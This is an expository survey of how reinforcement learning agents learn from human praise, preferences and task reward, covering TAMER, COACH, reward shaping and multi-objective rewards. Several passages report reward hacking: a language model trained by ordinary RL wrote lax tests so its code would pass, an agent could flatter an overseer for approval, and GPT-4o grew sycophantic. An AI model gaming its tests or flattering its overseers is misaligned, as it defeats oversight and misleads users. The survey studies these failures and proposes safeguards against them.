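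When an agent acts many times a second, TAMER spreads each rating over the actions the trainer could have been reacting to. If a robot acts every 33 milliseconds, TAMER may have to divide one rating equally among about 18 recent actions.

In 2018, Warnell and others extended TAMER to learn Atari Bowling from screen images, using a neural network to predict the trainers' ratings. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained agents played better than their trainers. This shows that people can train an agent to outperform them at a task, provided they can judge how well it is doing.

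TAMER has a weakness: it treats the size of a rating as a fixed property of an action. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using a rapid burst of rewards that added up to a large rating, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it started moving after the trainer gave it a single reward. Suppose the predicted rating was 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A new rating of 1 lowers the estimate for staying, and once that estimate falls below 3, the robot moves. Many people praise an action less once it is familiar, which can teach a TAMER agent to stop doing it.

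### Policy shaping: counting right and wrong

The size of the praise doesn't matter in policy shaping, which Griffith and others introduced in 2013 in an algorithm called Advise. The agent reads each piece of feedback as a label, "right" or "wrong", that says whether the action was the best one. It assumes that each label is correct with probability $C$, the trainer's consistency. If $\Delta_{s,a}$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for action $a$ in state $s$, the probability that the action is right is

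$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta_{s,a}}}{C^{\Delta_{s,a}} + (1-C)^{\Delta_{s,a}}}$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the agent starts at even odds and the trainer's errors are independent. Each "right" multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$ and each "wrong" divides them by it, so opposite labels cancel. With a consistency of $C = 0.8$, one "right" label makes the probability 0.8, two make it 0.94, and one "wrong" makes it 0.2. With $C = 0.5$, the trainer is guessing, so the probability stays at 0.5 regardless of the number of labels.

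The agent chooses each action in proportion to this probability, multiplied by any preference it has learned from task reward. If the teacher in the corridor only ever praises forward steps, the probability for stepping forward approaches 1 but the probability for stepping back stays at 0.5. An agent with no other information will then go forward at most two times in three. This formula therefore doesn't support the inference from one action to its alternatives that Ho and colleagues describe. A single "wrong" label for the step back would raise the rate of forward steps to about five in six.

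Griffith and others found that Advise outperformed other methods when a program supplied the feedback, and Cederborg and others later tested it with human trainers on the video game Pac-Man. Advise handles a trainer's occasional mistakes well, but it handles rising standards less well. If the trainer praised a roundabout step five times when the agent was a beginner, the trainer must label that step "wrong" five times before the agent again treats it as equally likely to be right or wrong.

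### Learning from silence

Neither TAMER nor policy shaping needs to interpret silence. Strategy-aware Bayesian learning, an algorithm by Loftin and others, does so because trainers differ in what they leave unsaid. It learns how often a trainer explicitly rewards correct actions and how often they explicitly punish wrong ones. Let $\mu_+$ be the probability that the trainer stays silent after a correct action and $\mu_-$ the probability that they stay silent after a wrong one. If the agent's earlier belief that the action was correct is $p$, and the trainer makes no mistakes, then after a silence

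$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,\mu_+}{p\,\mu_+ + (1-p)\,\mu_-}$$

Suppose the agent starts out 50% confident that its action was correct. If the trainer usually rewards correct actions but rarely punishes wrong ones, staying silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, silence lowers the agent's confidence to 10%. If the trainer usually punishes wrong actions but rarely rewards correct ones, with those percentages reversed, silence raises it to 90%. The agent can safely ignore silence only when the trainer is equally likely to stay silent after correct and wrong actions, because silence then carries no information.

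The teacher in the corridor belongs to the first group, since she praises every step forward and says nothing after a step back. An agent that had learned this would take her silence as evidence of disapproval, even though silence is not itself a punishment. This qualifies Ho and colleagues' claim that the absence of feedback is not a signal.

Designers can also give silence a fixed meaning. Chisari and colleagues trained a robot arm to do household tasks such as closing a microwave. Every action counts as good until the teacher presses a button, and later actions count for nothing until the teacher presses it again. The robot becomes more likely to repeat good actions and ignores the rest. Teachers can also take over and correct it. A teacher can label a whole attempt with one or two presses, but an inattentive teacher may approve everything by default.

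### COACH: praise as advantage

TAMER, policy shaping and strategy-aware Bayesian learning all assume that the same action deserves the same feedback no matter how good the learner has become. MacGlashan and colleagues doubted this. Other researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but the trainers might have been tired. In their dog experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues found a difference that tiredness can't explain. People tended to approve of a roundabout first step from a dog that used to do worse, and to disapprove of the same step from a dog that did not.

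An action's advantage can change sign as the learner's behavior changes. Suppose a state offers three actions worth 2, 6 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +4 for a learner that nearly always takes the worst action, and about −4 for one that nearly always takes the best. The advantage of the best action shrinks from about +8 to zero as the learner adopts it, which matches the way trainers phase out praise.

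The advantage account only partly fits the dog experiment. When a dog that has always taken the roundabout route takes it again, the step has an advantage of zero because it is what the dog usually does. Yet the trainers of these dogs disapproved of the step, on average at least as strongly as the trainers of dogs that had become worse. They seem to have compared the step with the best route rather than with the dog's habits. People may use both standards, giving credit for improvement and losing patience when there is none.

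MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on the advantage interpretation and called it COACH, for "convergent actor-critic by humans". In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy and $f$ is the trainer's feedback on action $a$, the update is

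$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, criticism moves it the other way, and silence leaves it unchanged. The agent receives more feedback on the actions it takes more often, and dividing by the action's probability corrects for this.

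In the corridor, an agent with a learning rate of 0.05 starts out equally likely to go forward or back from the middle cell. After one "+1", it goes forward about 51% of the time. Each further "+1" raises that probability slightly, and a step back leaves it unchanged. The agent doesn't add up the praise it expects to receive later, so it has no incentive to pace back and forth.

COACH also tolerates trainers who are generally generous or harsh. Averaged over the agent's choices in a state, the update is proportional to $\sum_a f(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$. If the trainer adds the same amount $v(s)$ to the feedback for every action in that state, the extra term is

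$$v(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Feedback equal to an action's value therefore teaches the same policy, on average, as feedback equal to its advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues use this to show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The guarantee requires feedback that equals the value or advantage on average, give or take such a constant. To give it, the trainer would have to know the learner's policy, but in practice people can only estimate that by watching.

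Praise often concerns more than the last action, so the version for robots keeps a fading record of recent choices, called an eligibility trace, and applies the feedback to all of them. On the TurtleBot, feedback of +1 or −1 used a trace that lost half its strength in under half a second. A special reward of +4 used a trace that took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions at once. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the algorithm matched feedback to the robot's behavior 0.2 seconds earlier.

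*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks, and Zhang and colleagues list it as tested in the video game Minecraft. Deep networks often learn by reusing stored experience, which suits TAMER better than COACH because a rating of an action's fixed quality remains useful, while praise for an improvement goes out of date once the learner has improved.

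### Comparing the algorithms

MacGlashan and colleagues compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH on a simulated 8-by-5 grid. The agent had to get from one corner to the other corner on the same edge while avoiding the six cells between them. A program gave feedback in one of three styles, and each combination of algorithm and style ran 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
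| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell, otherwise 0 | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable with a longer eligibility trace |
| The same, plus +1 for each correct action | Performed badly, because it avoided ending the episode | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage under the learner's current policy | Poor for most of training; 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | Typical run caught up with COACH after about 10 episodes; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

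Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was built for. Q-learning failed in the second row for the same reason as in the corridor problem, but on a larger grid. The third row favours COACH by design, since the program calculated exactly the quantity that COACH assumes. The comparison therefore shows that a wrong assumption about feedback harms performance, but it doesn't show which assumption matches the feedback people give.

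The experiment is also a loose test of TAMER. TAMER normally moves its estimate towards each rating, so it responds to the usual rating an action receives. The simplified rule that MacGlashan and colleagues give for this experiment instead adds a fraction of each rating to the estimate, so the agent responds to the total praise the action has received.

The robot trial used human feedback and a more standard version of TAMER. COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, and TAMER learned three. The two that TAMER failed to learn required the trainer to build a behaviour from parts. In one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave +4 for the whole sequence. Afterwards, a robot using COACH could find the cylinder without the ball. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately phased out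 rewards and gave larger ones for bigger improvements, so the trial shows what a skilled trainer can do with COACH but gives little evidence of how well it would work for a beginner.

These comparisons date from 2017 and used small tasks, and people still treat feedback as ordinary reward where that works. It worked earlier for training the controller of a prosthetic arm, and again in the 2025 experiment that turned brain responses into rewards for a simulated robot arm. A positive reward cycle can arise only if the agent can return to a situation and the trainer does not penalize it for returning, and some tasks do not meet both conditions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could work out which kind of feedback a trainer is giving and adapt to it.

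### Preferences that measure advantage

The same question arises when people compare two examples of behaviour instead of rating one. Developers of chatbots commonly train a reward model on such comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot score well on it. Christiano and others used this approach in 2017 with clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one or two seconds long. They assumed that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$ are the clips, the probability that someone prefers the first is

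$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The total within a clip is its partial return, because it leaves out whatever happens afterwards. Knox, one of TAMER's inventors, and his colleagues proposed an alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In their regret model, people prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. The formula stays the same, except that the optimal advantage replaces the reward $r$:

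$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

This is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other.

The two models make different predictions in a simple case. Suppose that each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. The highest possible total is 8 from the first cell and 9 from the middle one. One clip shows the agent stepping from the first cell to the middle, and the other shows it stepping back. Both steps give −1, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The step forward has an optimal advantage of −1 + 9 − 8 = 0, and the step back has −1 + 8 − 9 = −2. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the step forward about 88% of the time, which seems much closer to what viewers would choose.

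Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described people's preferences better than the partial-return model did. They also proved that a learner using the regret model can identify all the optimal policies, given unlimited data generated by that model. The partial-return model has no such guarantee in several common situations, even when it generates the data itself. With limited data, the regret model tended to produce better policies from both simulated and human preferences. Knox and colleagues left the use of the regret model with deep learning to future work.

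Training based on partial return works well, which is puzzling if partial return describes people poorly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where preferences follow the regret model but the designer assumes partial return. The training procedure is the same under both assumptions, so it learns the optimal advantage, which the designer then uses as a reward.

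If the learned advantage is exact, this mistake does not change which behaviour is best, whatever the agent's discount factor, because the best action in every state earns zero and any other action earns less than zero. No cycle can therefore earn a positive total. In the corridor, each lap of pacing would earn −2.

An error in the learned scores can bring the cycle back. When two clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the score of every step changes both totals equally, so the constant can't be inferred from comparing them. If the designer halves the optimal advantages in the corridor and adds 1, a step forward scores 1 and a step back scores 0. These are the same ratings that made the agent pace. The teacher ranked the steps correctly, and pacing raises the agent's total score only because of the added constant.

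Confusing reward, value and advantage does little harm when a chatbot receives one score for a complete answer and the episode ends there, because all three then rank the possible answers to a given question in the same order. The difference matters if developers train the chatbot to maximise its total score over a conversation. Suppose a complete answer scores 1 and ends the conversation, while a partial answer scores 0.6 and brings the user back. Five partial answers would total 3 before discounting, so the chatbot would do better by giving partial answers. Subtracting 1 from every score would leave the ranking of answers to each question unchanged, but the five partial answers would then total −2 and the complete one 0.

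## Combining praise with task reward

A trainer can praise or correct a step as soon as it happens, whereas task reward may arrive only when the task ends. But trainers make mistakes and accept mediocre work. Task reward is accurate by definition, because it defines success. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the benefits of both. Their TAMER agents had learned quickly from people's ratings, but many agents that learned from task reward eventually overtook them.

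### Four places for a second signal

Knox and Stone started with agents that people had already trained. They gave each agent's model of its trainer's ratings, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, to a new agent that learned from task reward using SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each value from the action the agent takes next, even if that action is not the best one. They tried eight ways of combining the two signals. The four most successful differ in where the praise enters, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts:

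| Method | Rule | What the praise changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | $R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta\hat{H}(s,a)$ | The reward, and through it every value that the agent learns |
| Q augmentation | $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta\hat{H}(s,a)$ | The choice of action and the updates to the values |
| Action biasing | The same sum, used only when choosing an action | The choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability $\beta$, take the action with the highest $\hat{H}$; otherwise choose as usual | Some choices, which the trainer's model takes over completely |

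Suppose an agent has learned from task reward that one action is worth 5 and another 4, and the trainer's predicted ratings for them are −1 and +1. With $\beta = 1$, action biasing adds these ratings to the values, giving 4 and 5, so the agent picks the second action. It then updates that action's value from task reward alone. If $\beta$ shrinks by 2% after every episode, it falls below 0.5 after 35 episodes, and the agent returns to the first action unless it has learned that the second is better.

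Knox and Stone tested the methods on Mountain Car, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The agent loses a point for every step before it reaches the top. They used the models from two of 19 trainers, the best and one from the middle of the group, and ran each method at least 30 times for 500 episodes. Action biasing collected the most reward with both models, followed by control sharing. Without praise, SARSA was still losing about 99 to 103 points per episode near the end of 1,000 episodes. Almost all the methods that had beaten it after 500 episodes also beat this result, so the benefit went beyond a faster start.

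The agent's initial value estimates affected how well the combinations worked. Designers often set these estimates above the true values to encourage exploration, and SARSA alone did best that way. If every estimate starts at 0 and the true values are around −100, an action's estimate falls whenever the agent tries it. Praise steers the agent towards good actions, so their estimates fall first, leaving the untried bad actions with higher estimates. Starting at about −120 avoided this problem, and nearly every combination then worked better.

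In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone compared the four methods again on Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing beat both SARSA and TAMER on both tasks, in total reward and final performance. Q augmentation did less well, and reward shaping made no significant difference to pole balancing even with the best value of $\beta$ tested. The methods did better the more directly they influenced the choice of action and the less they altered the value updates. Both tasks were small, and one of the authors trained the model for pole balancing, so the ranking may not hold for larger tasks or inexperienced trainers.

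In the 2012 paper, a trainer could also step in while the agent was already learning from task reward. The weight on praise rose in situations like those the trainer had recently commented on and faded elsewhere. Every condition did better than SARSA alone, but with only three runs per condition, the results were not statistically significant. On pole balancing, even the condition closest to SARSA earned almost twice as much reward as SARSA alone.

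Later researchers applied similar ideas to larger neural networks. Zhang and colleagues describe DQN-TAMER, which trains a TAMER agent and a task-reward agent side by side and acts on a weighted average of their policies. They also describe a method in which a person blocks catastrophic actions during training and a classifier learns to block them afterwards. This method resembles control sharing, except that the person can only veto actions.

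### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Reward shaping did poorly in these comparisons, but some forms of it come with a guarantee that the others lack. The general danger was already known from an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm taught to ride a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced bugs of this kind to the form of the bonus and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

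$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In a task that never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Either way, the total depends only on where the agent starts. The bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best.

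In the three-cell corridor, let the first cell have a potential of 0 and the middle cell 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Stepping forward to the middle earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. Pacing back and forth therefore earns a total discounted bonus of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

The step from the middle to the goal also earns −1, because the goal has a potential of 0. This apparent punishment for success does no harm, because the bonuses lower the values of stepping forward and stepping back by the same amount. If the task reward at the goal is 10, stepping forward from the middle is worth 10 without the bonuses and stepping back is worth 8.1. With the bonuses, the values are 9 and 7.1, so the difference is still 1.9.

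A good potential makes the right action obvious sooner. The ideal choice is the value of each state under the best policy, which is 9 for the first cell and 10 for the middle one. The task reward and the bonus then add up to

$$r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

which, on average, is the optimal advantage of the action. Both steps towards the goal score 0, and the step back scores −1.9. An agent can then choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would have no need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can also help. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals that the agent has reached.

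*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any added bonus without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

### Why praise is hard to turn into a potential

Ordinary praise rarely has the form of a potential. To give it that form, a trainer who praised progress would have to subtract the same total whenever the learner undid that progress, by whatever route. In the corridor, she would also have to criticise the final step. Most trainers of the virtual dogs left a net reward for making progress and then undoing it.

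One of the eight methods from 2010 built a potential from praise, using the highest predicted rating in each state, and had the least influence of the eight. In the corridor, the teacher gives +1 for the best step in either cell, so both cells would have the same potential and the agent would learn nothing from it about which is closer to the goal. Knox and Stone suggest that people's ratings mostly compare actions within a state and carry little information about which states are better. They add that their trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states.

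Praise fits more naturally if actions can have potentials too. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended the method in this way in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*. But as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, the bonus can discourage the action an expert wants to encourage. If that action has a potential of 1 and all others have 0, taking it earns 0 − 1 = −1 without discounting. The agent has to compensate by adding the potential back when it chooses an action. Knox and Stone note that, for common ways of choosing actions, the method is then equivalent to Q augmentation.

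Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted experts to specify the bonus directly, and proposed an automatic conversion. If $R^\dagger$ is the advice, the agent learns a second value function $\Phi$ whose reward is $-R^\dagger$. Once the learning has settled, and leaving out chance variation,

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a')$$

and rearranging gives $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = R^\dagger(s,a)$. The bonus has the form of a potential and, on average, equals the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, where the advice gave +1 for every move right or down. An agent that simply added the advice to its task reward got worse over 100 episodes, as it discovered that it could collect the advice without reaching the goal. An agent that used the conversion learned faster than one without advice.

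However, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the guarantee does not hold, because the converted advice can change the optimal policy. The conversion is meant to make the bonus equal the advice, but the agent then maximises task reward plus advice, the same sum that created the loop. Earlier tests missed the error because they did not check whether advice could lead the agent to settle on a worse policy. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer made the agent learn faster.

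Policy invariant explicit shaping is a simpler method. The agent learns its values from task reward alone, while a separate bias pushes its choices towards the advice and gradually fades to zero. In experiments, useful advice sped up learning, and misleading advice did not prevent the agent from finding the best policy. Ten years before this method was proposed, Knox and Stone's experiments had led them to favour action biasing, which is similar.

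Both methods treat task reward as the only measure of success. This makes sense if the trainer is helping an agent win a game whose score already measures everything that matters. But if a user praises a household robot for being quiet, and its task reward counts only clean floors, fading out the praise removes the only signal about noise, so praise has to remain part of the agent's objective.

### How far ahead to count praise

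An agent that keeps praise in its objective does not have to discount it at the same rate as task reward. It can estimate the two kinds of future reward separately, with discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_H$, and choose the action with the highest total:

$$Q^{\text{task}}_{\gamma}(s,a) + \beta\,Q^{\text{praise}}_{\gamma_H}(s,a)$$

A small $\gamma_H$ keeps the agent from counting an action's consequences twice when the trainer's rating already reflects them. Suppose the task reward at the end of the corridor is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\gamma_H$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1. From the middle cell, stepping forward scores 1 + 1 = 2 and stepping back scores 0.81 + 0 = 0.81, so the agent finishes the task. With a single discount factor of 0.9, it would keep pacing. Action biasing also adds only the predicted rating of the next action to a far-sighted estimate of task reward.

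A small discount factor would be a mistake for social signals that arrive long after the actions that led to them. A user's thanks at the end of a long conversation may depend on a question that a chatbot asked near the beginning. An agent that ignores later praise also can't foresee how that praise will affect its behavior. It may plan a route past a talkative user, intending to carry on with its task, and then stop for the praise when it gets there.

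Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015) studied discounting in agents that learned only from people. In tasks that end at a goal, far-sighted agents often fell into positive reward cycles because people gave more reward than punishment, so short-sighted learning worked better. Far-sighted learning succeeded when the researchers removed the ending and sent the agent back to the start each time it reached the goal. The corridor shows why this can work. If the agent returns to the first cell immediately, walking to the goal repeatedly earns praise at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while pacing is still worth only 5.26. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's far-sighted agent as a way to reduce the harm from overly positive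 trainers. However, generous praise still caused problems in continuing tasks when the agent updated nearby states more often than distant ones, as agents in large environments usually must.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use short-sighted learning as a safety measure in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their concern is reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward that the agent does not deserve. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the early action because the reward follows it. MONA adjusts each action using only

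$$r_t + h(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $h$ is an overseer's approval of the action. The overseer considers how useful the action is likely to be later, so the agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and not from the rewards that eventually arrive.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA prevented this because passing the tests could not reinforce the model's earlier choice of tests.

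Adding approval to the reward might not have been enough. Suppose an overseer gives strict tests an approval score of 0.7 and lax ones 0.4, and the program later earns a reward of 1 if it passes, which it does 60% of the time with strict tests and always with lax ones. An agent that adds the later reward to the approval expects 1.3 for strict tests and 1.4 for lax ones, so it learns to write lax tests. Under MONA, the agent compares only the approval scores for the first step, 0.7 and 0.4, so it learns to write strict tests.

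A MONA agent learns to make a move only if the overseer sees its merit or it brings an immediate reward. This makes the agent safer, but it can also make it less capable, because the agent can miss an odd-looking first move that ordinary reinforcement learning could discover leads to an excellent result. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, so an agent can still learn to flatter the overseer if flattery wins immediate approval.

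### One number or several

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, including social ones. On this view, a robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen would eventually have to learn what the people in it want, because they can help or get in its way. It could treat praise as an observation, like the sound of a boiling kettle, and learn what usually follows, without needing to find the praise itself rewarding. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't show how much experience a robot would need.

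Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that many tasks involve conflicting objectives and that agents should often receive a reward for each one. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues describe these rewards as a vector, a list of numbers that each measure performance on a different objective. A cleaning robot's vector might have one number for clean floors and another for the approval of the people nearby.

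Maximising a weighted sum of the components can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose the robot has three policies. The first earns 10 points for cleaning and 0 for approval, the second earns 0 and 10, and the third earns 4 and 4. If cleaning has a weight of $w$ and approval $1 - w$, the first two policies score $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, so at least one scores 5 or more. The third always scores 4, so no choice of weights selects it. A robot that maximised the smaller of its two totals would choose it. Choosing between the first two policies at random each day would average 5 and 5, which might be preferable if only long-run averages matter, but the third policy matters if every day should be acceptable.

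Other goals cannot be written as a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks that specify which policies are acceptable, tasks that rank policies, and tasks that rank sequences of behaviour. They prove that each kind includes tasks that have no suitable Markov reward in some environments.

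In one example of this type, a robot serves two guests in turn and should joke with exactly one of them. Let $x$ be the extra reward for joking with the first guest and $y$ the extra reward for joking with the second, both counted from the start. Joking with neither earns 0, joking with only one earns $x$ or $y$, and joking with both earns $x + y$. Both acceptable policies must earn more than joking with neither, so $x$ and $y$ must be positive, but then joking with both earns the most.

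This limit depends on what counts as the state. If the robot's state includes whether it joked with the first guest, a single reward can favour joking with the second only when it did not joke with the first. A vector of rewards would not solve the problem by itself, because a weighted sum of Markov rewards is another Markov reward. The designer would have to combine the totals in some other way, for example by rewarding an episode only if it contains exactly one joke.

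*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives five conditions under which a single number, a Markov reward, can represent preferences between possible outcomes. Four are standard in the theory of rational choice, such as the requirement that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The fifth roughly requires that adding the same experience to the beginning of two futures should not reverse the choice between them. The robot that judges each day by the smaller of its two totals breaks this condition, because it prefers an afternoon that brings approval after a morning of hard cleaning, but prefers to clean after a morning of compliments.

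These results conflict less than their titles suggest. The argument for a single reward number is strongest as a claim about what a reward can represent, if the state contains enough information and the designer's preferences are consistent. It leaves largely open whether anyone can find the right reward or whether an agent can learn from it in reasonable time. Adding history to the state can make almost any rule expressible, but it also gives the agent many more states to learn about. Algorithms by Abel and colleagues can help with designing the reward when the environment is small enough to write down in full. They find a suitable reward if one exists and report if none does.

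Keeping separate estimates also makes an agent easier to inspect. For a fixed policy and a single discount factor, the value of a sum of rewards equals the sum of their values:

$$Q^\pi_{R+H}(s,a) = Q^\pi_R(s,a) + Q^\pi_H(s,a)$$

An agent that stores the values from task reward and praise separately can behave exactly like one that stores only their total. But if an action is worth 10, the agent's designer can see whether 9 of those points come from the task or from praise, which the total alone doesn't show. The designer can also change the weights on task reward and praise and immediately recalculate the value of the existing policy, although finding the best policy for the new weights may take more training.

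### Language models with several rewards

Developers of language models often combine rewards by simple addition. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model to reason using a reward for correct answers. The model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the model slightly less accurate but easier to read. A later stage of training also added rewards from models that predict people's preferences. DeepSeek limited the influence of these rewards by using them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The same year, OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to the sum used to train GPT-4o, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic.

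Adding the rewards can also hide differences between them when the algorithm rescales the total. Many developers use group relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to a question and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose the model gives two answers, and there is one reward for correctness and another for following the user's instructions. The worse answer earns neither. If the better answer earns one reward, the totals are 1 and 0, which the algorithm rescales to +1 and −1. If it earns both, the totals are 2 and 0, but these are also rescaled to +1 and −1, so the model gets no extra encouragement for satisfying both criteria.

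*GDPO* (2026), from researchers at Nvidia, avoids this by rescaling each reward separately before adding them. In the example, the better answer scores +1 when it earns one reward and +2 when it earns both. The researchers report better results than with the usual method on tool use, mathematics and programming. But when a reward barely varies, rescaling it separately exaggerates small differences. Predicted approval scores of 0.50 and 0.51 for two answers become −1 and +1, so a difference that may be only noise counts as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

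## Keeping learned behaviour when the teacher is gone

Suppose a household robot is quiet only because its owner praises it. If the praise stops and the robot keeps learning, each quiet hour lowers its estimate of the value of being quiet, and eventually it gets noisy again. Psychologists call this extinction. Ho and colleagues point out that people often stop giving feedback once a learner has succeeded, so an agent that maximises praise can begin to lose a skill soon after mastering it.

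In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid experiment, the behaviour disappears because the reward for it changes when the caregiver leaves. Ignoring discounting, going to a green square three steps away gave a total reward of 0.4 − 3 × 0.045 = 0.265 while she was present and −0.135 after she left. Turning on the spot carried no penalty, so it became one of the best things the agent could do.

A designer can prevent extinction by switching off learning when the teacher leaves, but the agent then can't adapt when its surroundings change. An agent that treats praise as information about value retains what it learned for longer, because it does not treat silence as negative feedback. Ho and colleagues expect even these values to fade if the agent never finds the reward that justified them. Changing what the agent finds rewarding is a more lasting solution.

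### Adopting the teacher's rewards

In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, a mentor praises a student called Allen for writing short, clear sentences, a style Allen doesn't care for at first. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing this way because he now finds it satisfying. Ho and colleagues use the term "reward update" for this change, in which the learner comes to find rewarding what the teacher finds rewarding. Researchers in child development call it internalization.

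Updating a reward differs from learning that something leads to praise. A baby who hears "Great job!" when she tastes avocado may learn to value avocado as a way of getting praise. If she has updated her rewards, she enjoys the avocado itself. An internalized reward can also lead to new behaviour, because a child who enjoys sharing has a reason to look for new ways to share rather than repeat only what earned praise.

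Ho and colleagues argue that a learner on its own has little reason to change its rewards, because it can judge a new reward only by the ones it already has. If avocado leads to something it already likes, it can simply give avocado a high value, which will fall if the connection breaks. A learner that rewrote its rewards freely might also stop seeking what it needs to survive. Other people provide outside evidence about which rewards are worth having. If the healthiest adults around a child enjoy avocados, learning to like them too may improve her health, and natural selection could favour children who do so. It could also favour trusting one's parents in particular.

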